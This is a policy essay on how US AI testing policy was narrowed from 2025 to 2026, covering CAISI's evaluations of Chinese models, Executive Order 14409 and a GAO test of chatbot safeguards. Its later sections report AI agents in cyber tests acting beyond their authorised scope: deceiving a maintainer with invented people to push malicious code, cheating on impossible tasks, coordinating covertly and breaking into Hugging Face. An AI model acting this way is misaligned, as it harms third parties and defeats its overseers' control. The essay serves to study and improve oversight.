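On 3 June, Lutnick announced that the US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. That evening he told guests at a Washington gala that it would be a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The center stayed inside NIST, as Anthropic had hoped.

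The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the duties of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many of the statement's phrases resemble the companies' replies, but several more closely resemble the White House memorandum of October 2024.

| CAISI's mandate, June 2025 | Closest match in the four replies, March 2025 | Closest match in the memorandum's passages on testing, October 2024 |
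|---|---|---|
| "industry's primary point of contact" | Lehane: a single "front door" | "primary United States Government point of contact" |
| "voluntary agreements" with developers | Anthropic: build on the agreements already signed; Frontier Model Forum: "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations" | "voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing" |
| "unclassified evaluations" | None | "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" |
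| "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Lehane: "cyber, CBRN"; similar lists in the other replies | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy" |
| "demonstrable risks" | Frontier Model Forum: "credible risks" | None |
| "malign foreign influence" and "backdoors" in adversaries' systems | Lehane: "back doors or malign influence" | None |
| Compare American and adversary systems | Lehane: compare American AI with that of "competitors and adversaries" | None |
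| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad | Google: combat "restrictive foreign AI barriers" | None |

The list of risks is the row that most strongly suggests CAISI's June mandate was edited from the memorandum rather than written from the companies' letters. The mandate names the same three risks as the memorandum, in the same order, but omits the next one, "system autonomy". It also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. President Biden had given nuclear risk to the Energy Department, whereas three of the four replies used the term CBRN, which includes both kinds of weapon. An official working from the letters would probably have used that term too.

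The institute also already had the role that OpenAI called a "front door". An October 2024 White House fact sheet, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, described the institute as American industry's "primary port of contact in the U.S. Government".

The mandate omits "system autonomy" and the memorandum's sentence on privacy, discrimination and free expression. It also doesn't mention testing models before release, which the memorandum had required and the Frontier Model Forum had supported. CAISI could still do all of this testing under voluntary agreements, since Lutnick did not forbid it. But its staff could no longer point to an instruction if a developer or a superior asked why they were testing for bias or autonomy.

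The word "demonstrable" does not come from either set of documents. None of the four replies applied it to the risks a tester should examine, although Google wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI only where this was "demonstrably necessary". Lutnick's department did not define it. It could mean risks that somebody has already shown to exist, or risks that a tester could show with an experiment. Neither meaning necessarily excludes misalignment, because the British trading experiment had already demonstrated a model lying to its manager. The word "capabilities" is a greater obstacle to testing for misalignment, because CAISI was to lead evaluations of "capabilities that may pose risks to national security". A tendency to deceive is a propensity rather than a capability, so a strict reader could say that measuring it was not CAISI's job.

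Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The criticism was odd because the US AISI could not regulate companies or stop releases. He then gave its successor a mission mostly about national security.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, who welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name". ARI had campaigned to save the institute, so it had reason to call the result a success. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. ARI's view is closer to the truth for the people testing models for weapons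 and cyber risks, while Carvao's fits the parts of the remit that the institute had barely begun to use.

### The Action Plan

The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, one day after the president's deadline. Its plan for testing American models stays close to CAISI's mandate. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, working with developers and with agencies that had relevant expertise. This time the list of risks included nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as explosives.

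Three recommendations dealt with bias. Under the first, NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance that some civil-society groups had hoped to extend. Under the second, agencies would buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias", which was also the subject of a purchasing order the president issued the same day. Under the third, CAISI would test for bias, but only in Chinese models and only for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

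The plan covers control more fully than the companies' replies do. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It wanted the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs), control systems and resistance to attack. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for several things, including "use control". But its main stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and it did not ask CAISI to check each new frontier model for signs that it might resist correction. The White House treated loss of control as a subject for research, much as IFP had treated unexpected behaviour in its reply.

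Evaluations could also address social harms, though outside frontier testing. NIST and CAISI were to publish guidance to help federal agencies evaluate their own AI systems, including for "compliance with existing law". An agency could use it to test its hiring software for discrimination. Regulators were also to explore using evaluations when they apply the law to AI. This is close to the arrangement Google favoured, in which sector regulators judge particular uses.

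OpenAI did not get the exchange it wanted, because companies gained no protection from state laws by letting CAISI test their models. The White House instead recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI funding, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. It said in the same passage that it did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Agencies could pressure states this way without Congress.

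Anthropic was pleased with the plan overall. It wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" its own reply, praised the research on interpretability and control, and called for more investment in CAISI. It also encouraged the government to focus the center's work on "the most unique and acute national security risks". This comes closer to explicitly requesting a narrow scope than anything in its March letter, but the administration had already settled on that scope. Anthropic still wanted developers to report publicly on their safety tests, and it opposed blocking state laws while the federal government failed to act.

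### Did the companies shape the mandate?

There were more than 10,000 replies, so any plan the White House wrote would have resembled some of them. The replies could also resemble the mandate because companies were repeating what officials had already decided, or choosing the language most likely to save an institute they wanted to keep.

The case that companies influenced the government is strongest on foreign models. OpenAI's phrase "back doors or malign influence" reappears in June in almost the same words, and the memorandum's passages on testing contain nothing like it. Officials could have borrowed the phrase without acknowledgment, because OpenAI's reply carries a notice allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution". But the company and the government could also have arrived at it separately. DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington in January, IFP had also asked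 the institute to examine foreign models, and "malign influence" was already a common term among American intelligence officials.

What the companies failed to get is also evidence of how much influence they had. OpenAI did not get preemption, and compulsory testing, which Anthropic had raised as a possibility, appears in neither the mandate nor the plan. If the companies had dictated terms, more of the requests that mattered most to them would probably have been adopted. But a company could still have influenced some passages without influencing others.

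The timing is consistent with companies echoing the administration, at least on bias. President Trump, Vice President Vance and NIST had all made their views known before most of the replies arrived. Lehane opened with a line from the president's January order and quoted Vance a few lines later. Google borrowed Vance's phrase "lightning in a bottle" for both its reply and its public summary of the reply. It also complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, and was glad that this was beginning to change.

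The timing does less to explain why the companies focused on weapons. By mid-March officials had turned against the word "safety", but they had not said publicly what the institute should test or whether it would continue to exist, so the companies had no new testing policy to echo. They may have been repeating the Biden administration's policy, which had already put weapons and cyberattacks first.

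There is good evidence of an attempt to save the US AISI, though more of it comes from trade and advocacy groups than from the developers. In October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, ITI and ARI (2024) led more than 60 organisations in asking Congress to make the institute permanent in law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed. The signatories wanted the institute to test the "resilience and safety of AI systems" before release, and did not limit this testing to national security.

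Five of those organisations, including ARI and TechNet, joined three other groups in signing another letter, to Lutnick, on 10 March 2025. By then NIST had fired 73 probationary staff, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025). In the letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), the groups recognised "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" and, in the same paragraph, warned against shrinking NIST. The letter does not use the word "safety", and the five organisations had changed their vocabulary within five months.

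None of the frontier developers signed the March letter in its own name. Anthropic's reply, sent four days earlier, fits the pattern best, because it asked the administration to preserve the US AISI and described its purpose as testing for national-security risks. Google's reply fits poorly, because it named only NIST and the Commerce Department, and a company trying to save the US AISI would presumably have mentioned it. OpenAI's "perhaps" also did little to defend the institute.

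On this record, the administration became hostile to fairness work on its own, before the companies made their request. The list of weapons and cyber risks came mainly from the previous administration. Anthropic and the trade groups probably helped make the case for keeping a testing body, but nobody has shown that their letters changed Lutnick's mind, and he had spoken well of NIST before they wrote.

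Later events also give reason to doubt that business in general wanted fairness taken out of federal guidance. In February 2026, ten industry groups, including TechNet and the American Bankers Association, urged Lutnick to keep the NIST framework that the Action Plan had marked for revision, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). They argued that their members needed its common language and standards. Tech lobbyists expected officials to revise it anyway. That May, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its research consortium as well, and The National (2026) reported that the consortium would concentrate on innovation and adoption. However, the ten groups did not speak for the frontier developers, and their support for the framework did not necessarily extend to every reference to bias in it.

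Better evidence would have to come from inside the government and the companies. Dated drafts of CAISI's mandate would show whether "system autonomy" was removed before or after 6 March, and whether the passage on back doors was added after OpenAI's letter. Emails and meeting records could show who proposed the word "demonstrable". Early drafts of the companies' replies would be just as useful. If Anthropic's staff first wrote a request for tests of deception, then cut it after the February reports that the institute's staff were about to be fired, that would suggest the company was trying to save the institute. If no draft contained such a request, the company may have thought that weapons mattered more.

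The companies' conduct after CAISI was established is weaker evidence of why they had narrowed their requests. A company that had done so only to protect the institute should have widened its request once the institute was out of danger. Some companies did ask for tests of loss of control in 2026, but they may instead have changed their minds, because by then the models were far more capable and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

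## What the narrowed tests covered in practice

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, almost four months after Lutnick set out the center's mandate. DeepSeek was an obvious choice because Anthropic and OpenAI had both written to the White House about its R1 model in March, and the White House had since told CAISI, in the Action Plan, to study Chinese models and publish its findings.

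### The DeepSeek evaluation

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. For comparison, CAISI also tested Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1, on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more of the cyber and software engineering tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

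The security tests showed larger gaps. In one, the testers exposed AI agents to malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test, the testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, and the American models with 8%.

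Only part of the evaluation concerned danger. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Like the cost figure, this mainly shows how American companies were doing against a Chinese rival. Lutnick presented the results in terms of that competition, announcing that "American AI dominates".

The security results were more useful to outsiders. For example, a business can use the hijacking result to choose a model for an agent that handles its email. But these were still tests of misuse, in which an attacker or a malicious user caused each harmful act.

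### Chinese state narratives as a form of bias

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It treated this as foreign influence, but it was also measuring a kind of bias, a slant that users had not asked for.

In November, CAISI repeated the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers asked questions in four languages and calculated the share of the party's talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the agreement.

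CAISI gave the same test to GPT-5 for comparison, so the government was already scoring an American model for political slant, though only slant towards Beijing.

Foreign influence can reasonably be treated differently from other kinds of bias, because a hostile government may deliberately slant a widely used model and keep adjusting the slant to suit its aims, whereas ordinary bias has no adversary behind it. That could justify testing Chinese models first. But CAISI's test measured only the answers and could not show who had caused the slant, so the difference is in why officials cared about the result. A testing body that can measure one kind of bias can't easily argue that bias in general is too vague to measure.

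### CAISI's later evaluations

By December 2026, NIST had listed CAISI assessments of four more Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The table shows what five of the center's evaluations covered.

| Models | Published | Skills tested | Security and safeguards | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Several, including cyber and software engineering | Hijacking and jailbreaks | Yes |
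| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall ability and cyber | Hijacking, jailbreaks, and refusals in cyber and biology | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Cyber | Refusals in cyber | No |

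The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows how much of this work was about international competition. CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing, in which models are like students and benchmark tasks are like exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. From scores like these, CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading models.

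Cyber skill made up only a fifth of that score, because CAISI gave five subjects equal weight. The other subjects included competition mathematics and abstract puzzles. Such skills may matter to national security in the long run, but doing well in a mathematics contest doesn't show that a model can help someone attack a power station.

The evaluation also showed the value of an independent tester. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 performed about as well as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept some private, and on those tests V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavorable to American companies.

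The two evaluations of July 2026 were closer to conventional security work. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers told each model to attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. No one was defending the network, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected systems.

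None of the five evaluations reported testing whether a model would deceive its operators, resist correction or take harmful actions unrequested. The test for state narratives came closest because it measured a tendency, but it covered only what a model said about Chinese politics. The testers in the Kimi K3 exercise switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is sensible in a capability evaluation, but it shows little about how the models behave in ordinary use.

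CAISI may have tested for such behaviour without publishing the results. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed testing agreements, and Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to match CAISI's new directives. The public learned about some of this work only from the companies. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its work with NIST had uncovered two new weaknesses in one of its agents. An attacker could have combined them with a hijacking technique to take control of the computer the agent was using, CyberScoop reported.

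### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new testing process that gave the leading role to security agencies. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, he gave officials 60 days to set up four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
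2. The director of the NSA, the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

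The 30-day window ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may happen before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August, and the public might not get it until October. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer only a few days. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

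Taking part is voluntary, and the president wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the process could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

The criteria are narrow because the threshold depends only on cyber capability. A specialised model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, and neither would a model with modest hacking ability that often deceived its users. The companies' own 2025 list had included CBRN weapons as well as cyberattacks, so on paper this process was narrower than what they had asked for.

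The gap may be smaller in practice. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so a model that is good at biology will often be good at hacking too. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, with the model matching an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability. The order also doesn't forbid agencies from testing a covered model for other risks once they have access, and CAISI could still test for biological risks under its own agreements.

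The Commerce Department plays only a minor part. The three lead agencies must consult it, through NIST, when they design the system, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it when deciding which models qualify. In 2024, by contrast, President Biden had told the department to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. Some officials thought the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

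Three days after signing the order on frontier testing, President Trump told the national-security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. The testing order has no equivalent instruction for models that everyone else will use.

### The halt to public reports

In the week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

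Republican Senator Ted Budd objected on 30 June. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the NSA's cyber expertise and asked only that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and that published findings help other researchers build better tests.

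The halt was partial. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint work on Kimi K3 six days later. It has since issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 2027. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks developed in partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). By then the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

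There was still no public report focused on a new American model. All the model assessments on NIST's list since the 2025 renaming are about Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons. No regular series of reports on American models existed before the halt, and the halt made it less likely that one would begin.

### A framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said in early August that the agencies had finished their framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as voluntary cybersecurity assessments. But the administration didn't publish the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain,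 whose testers depend on the same companies for access.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the process (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages with almost all the useful content blacked out, as screenshots in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) show. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

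Secrecy would matter less if a company could safely ignore the process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber skills, so a competitor might doubt that it could refuse a test. The NSA's threshold would then work much like a licence condition that neither the public nor most companies' staff could read.

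### The case for secrecy

The White House argued that parts of the evaluation needed to stay secret, according to TechRadar. That is right for some parts, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, and the score is then a poor measure of the model's skill. CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 is evidence for keeping some tests private, because V4 looked weaker on CAISI's tests, some of which were private, than on those DeepSeek had chosen.

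Cyber tests can also reveal sensitive information. A realistic test might use an unfixed software flaw or show which attack methods the NSA considers most dangerous. Criminals could also use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to learn which model to use and how to get past its safeguards. Companies are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets. OpenAI asked for that protection in 2025.

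These are arguments for hiding test questions, software flaws and proprietary details, but they don't show that the government has to hide which kinds of risk it tests for, how it checks its own methods or what rules apply to every company. When CAISI evaluated V4, it kept some of its tests private but named its benchmarks, explained its scoring and disclosed that it had estimated one result from a subset of the samples. An outside expert could criticize that work without seeing the private questions.

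Nobody outside the government can check the NSA's process. Researchers can't tell whether the test exaggerates a model's skills, and companies can't tell whether officials treated a rival more gently. The text of the order and the official's description both suggest that the testing covers only cyber, but outsiders can't rule out that the full framework covers more. Government testing was supposed to free the public from having to trust developers' own results, but if the government's results are also secret, the public has to trust both.

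The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so even if everyone acts in good faith, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards. Their staff already work on classified projects and do not depend on AI developers for money. This assessment would take time, but it would provide an outside check without making the tests public.

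The UK AISI has shown that a security body can be open about an embarrassing result. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that on 4 August the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and said it had changed its procedures. The institute could have cited security as a reason to keep the incident quiet.

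### Money and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It has had trouble funding its work and keeping leaders. In April 2026, officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. These details come from an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

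The story reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that political staff might soften or suppress findings that were inconvenient for AI companies. Others thought that a closer connection to the president could bring the center more of the influence and money it needs.

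The center was never fully independent, since it belongs to a department whose head the president appoints. Lutnick had written its mandate and used its DeepSeek results to promote American AI. Its protection from political interference came mostly from NIST's reputation for careful measurement and from publishing enough detail for others to check. A move towards the White House would weaken the first, and the halt had already weakened the second. Either change would be less worrying alone. If the center published its methods and results, outsiders might notice interference.

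### The audit office's test

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, ran its own secret tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most widely used AI platforms. Its 61-page report, *Artificial Intelligence*, became public on 18 November 2026.

The GAO investigators chose two scenarios after talking to experts: a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. All four platforms produced plans the GAO considered feasible, each in under 12 hours, with details such as targets, times and methods. The companies mostly replied that they were continuing to improve their safeguards, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

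The GAO tested products that anyone could use, so it didn't need early access. This was also a limitation, because people were already using the platforms when the investigators found the problem. The test showed that safeguards failed, but not how much danger the platforms added. To measure this uplift, the investigators would have needed a comparison group working without AI.

A low compliance rate under a single jailbreak is weak evidence of safety, because a determined person can try many approaches over several hours. In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, American models complied with only 8% of malicious requests under one common jailbreak, which made them look far safer than DeepSeek's. The GAO's investigators, however, succeeded with every platform they tested. The two results don't contradict each other, since the tests used different models and requests.

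Both scenarios fell outside the threshold in Executive Order 14409. The president wanted to protect critical infrastructure from hackers, but the investigators' plans for attacking the grid involved a drone in one case and firearms in the other. The Action Plan listed explosives as a risk, but the four companies' 2025 replies did not include them among their examples. A short list of threats therefore left out some national-security attacks that ordinary chatbots would help to plan.

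The GAO's published findings identified the platform behind each plan only by letter, so neither would-be attackers looking for the most helpful platform nor customers looking for the safest could tell which it was. But Congress and the public learned that all four had failed. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the investigation and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, said one of her first hearings would be about AI risks.

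## Misalignment and loss of control as the missing subject

Like most government testers before them, the GAO's investigators posed as a person with a harmful plan and looked at how far an AI model would help. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. None of the examples the companies gave the White House in 2025 describes an attack that an AI started without being told to.

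### What a test for attackers leaves out

People who run biological and cyber tests assume that a person starts the harm, that the model does its best when asked, and that the danger begins when the developer releases the model. All three assumptions can be wrong for misalignment.

Suppose two models each solve 45 of 100 hacking challenges. The first stops when its instructions forbid a step. The second, in one of every thousand runs, attacks a computer outside the exercise because that would help it finish. Both would get the same score on a cyber test. An official could use that score to judge what a criminal could do with either model, but it would be almost no help to a company deciding which one it can leave running overnight.

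| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Biological: do novices do better with the model than without it? | How much the model helps someone who wants to make a pathogen | Whether the model would take a harmful step that nobody requested |
| Cyber: can the model break into a practice network when told to? | The skill available to an attacker, or to a model acting on its own | Whether the model would attack a target that nobody gave it |
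| Propensity: does the model take a forbidden shortcut when its task is hard or impossible? | How often it oversteps in that setting | How it would act elsewhere, whether it recognised the test, and how much damage it could do |

Propensity tests also need more runs, because a rare act can still matter when a model works all day. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of its runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is:

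1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the behaviour appears on average once in 1,000 runs, a test of 122 runs has only an 11% chance of catching it. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. At a company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times daily. Even these estimates assume that the model acts the same way in a test as it does at work.

Testing for misalignment also needs to happen earlier than testing for misuse. Most outsiders cannot misuse a model before its developer releases it, so testing for misuse shortly before release makes sense, but a misaligned model can do harm as soon as its developer starts using it internally. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that misaligned models were more likely to lead to catastrophe through its own internal use than through use by customers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had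 argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them just before release was therefore inadequate for managing the risk.

### What METR told the White House

METR answered the OSTP request on 15 March 2025, a day after the Frontier Model Forum did. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* asked officials to plan for AI systems that could work alone for longer and were getting better at AI research, in a feedback loop that "could be very destabilizing". METR also thought AI systems would plausibly develop unintended or malign goals, hide them and resist attempts to remove them.

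METR wanted the government to lead in writing standards for how and when developers should measure two groups of capabilities. One group, which the companies' replies also covered, was CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The other was long-running autonomy, automated AI research and "control subversion", a model's ability to get around the measures meant to control it. METR included the second group because these abilities amplify other risks. For example, a model that can work unsupervised for a week can do more harm if it has a bad aim, whether the aim came from a user or from training.

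METR also wanted officials to measure how far the leading developers had automated their own research. It asked officials to prepare for rules that might require reports on large training runs and outside oversight of safety plans.

METR described this gap to the same officials at the time, in language about public safety and national security. But its reply is weaker evidence against the companies than it seems, because METR wanted developers to do the measuring and listed only capabilities to measure. A test of control subversion shows how well a model could escape control if it tried, not whether it would try. METR gave unintended goals as a reason for action but proposed no test for them. Georgetown's researchers also chose a capability when they asked the US AISI to test a model's "capacity for deception". Even the groups most worried about misalignment in early 2025 mostly asked for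 tests of what models could do.

METR's concern about AI research became much less hypothetical over the next 20 months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. None of the four companies' replies had asked government testers to examine models' ability to automate research, although the American and British institutes had measured one part of it in late 2024.

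### Alignment work at a security institute

When Britain's technology secretary renamed the UK AISI in 2025, he kept risks "from the models themselves" in its remit. In July 2026, the institute's staff found such a risk while testing for something else. The UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise comparing two practice networks, in which staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure the models' full skill, staff gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters.

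In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

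These figures can be read as a crude measure of each model's propensity to overstep. Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The rates are not a reliable guide to other settings, because this one was unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left material on the public internet that later agents found and used. But a company would want to know about the gap between the models before choosing one, and a cyber score would not have shown it.

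The UK AISI concluded that the main agent had acted this way to finish its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A set-up mistake had led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but this was only part of the explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. The institute could not be certain when the main agent understood that its targets were real.

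A cyber test revealed misalignment, but by luck. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems, while nobody was watching the runs for misbehaviour as they happened. Staff later studied the incident as both an alignment problem and a security failure. They wrote that harm could come from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope" inside a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models. They said they would build monitoring to catch such actions live, and planned an outside review by METR.

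The institute then began publishing work on the subject. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on follow-up studies that October, in which the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. A researcher at the institute is also one of the five people named in Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures. The British institute's staff have done this work even though its name includes the word "security", so a focus on national security need not have kept CAISI's staff from doing it.

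### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents were also taking a cyber test when they attacked Hugging Face. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another and set up a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out the investigation for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

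OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the activity came from an internal model that the company described as highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

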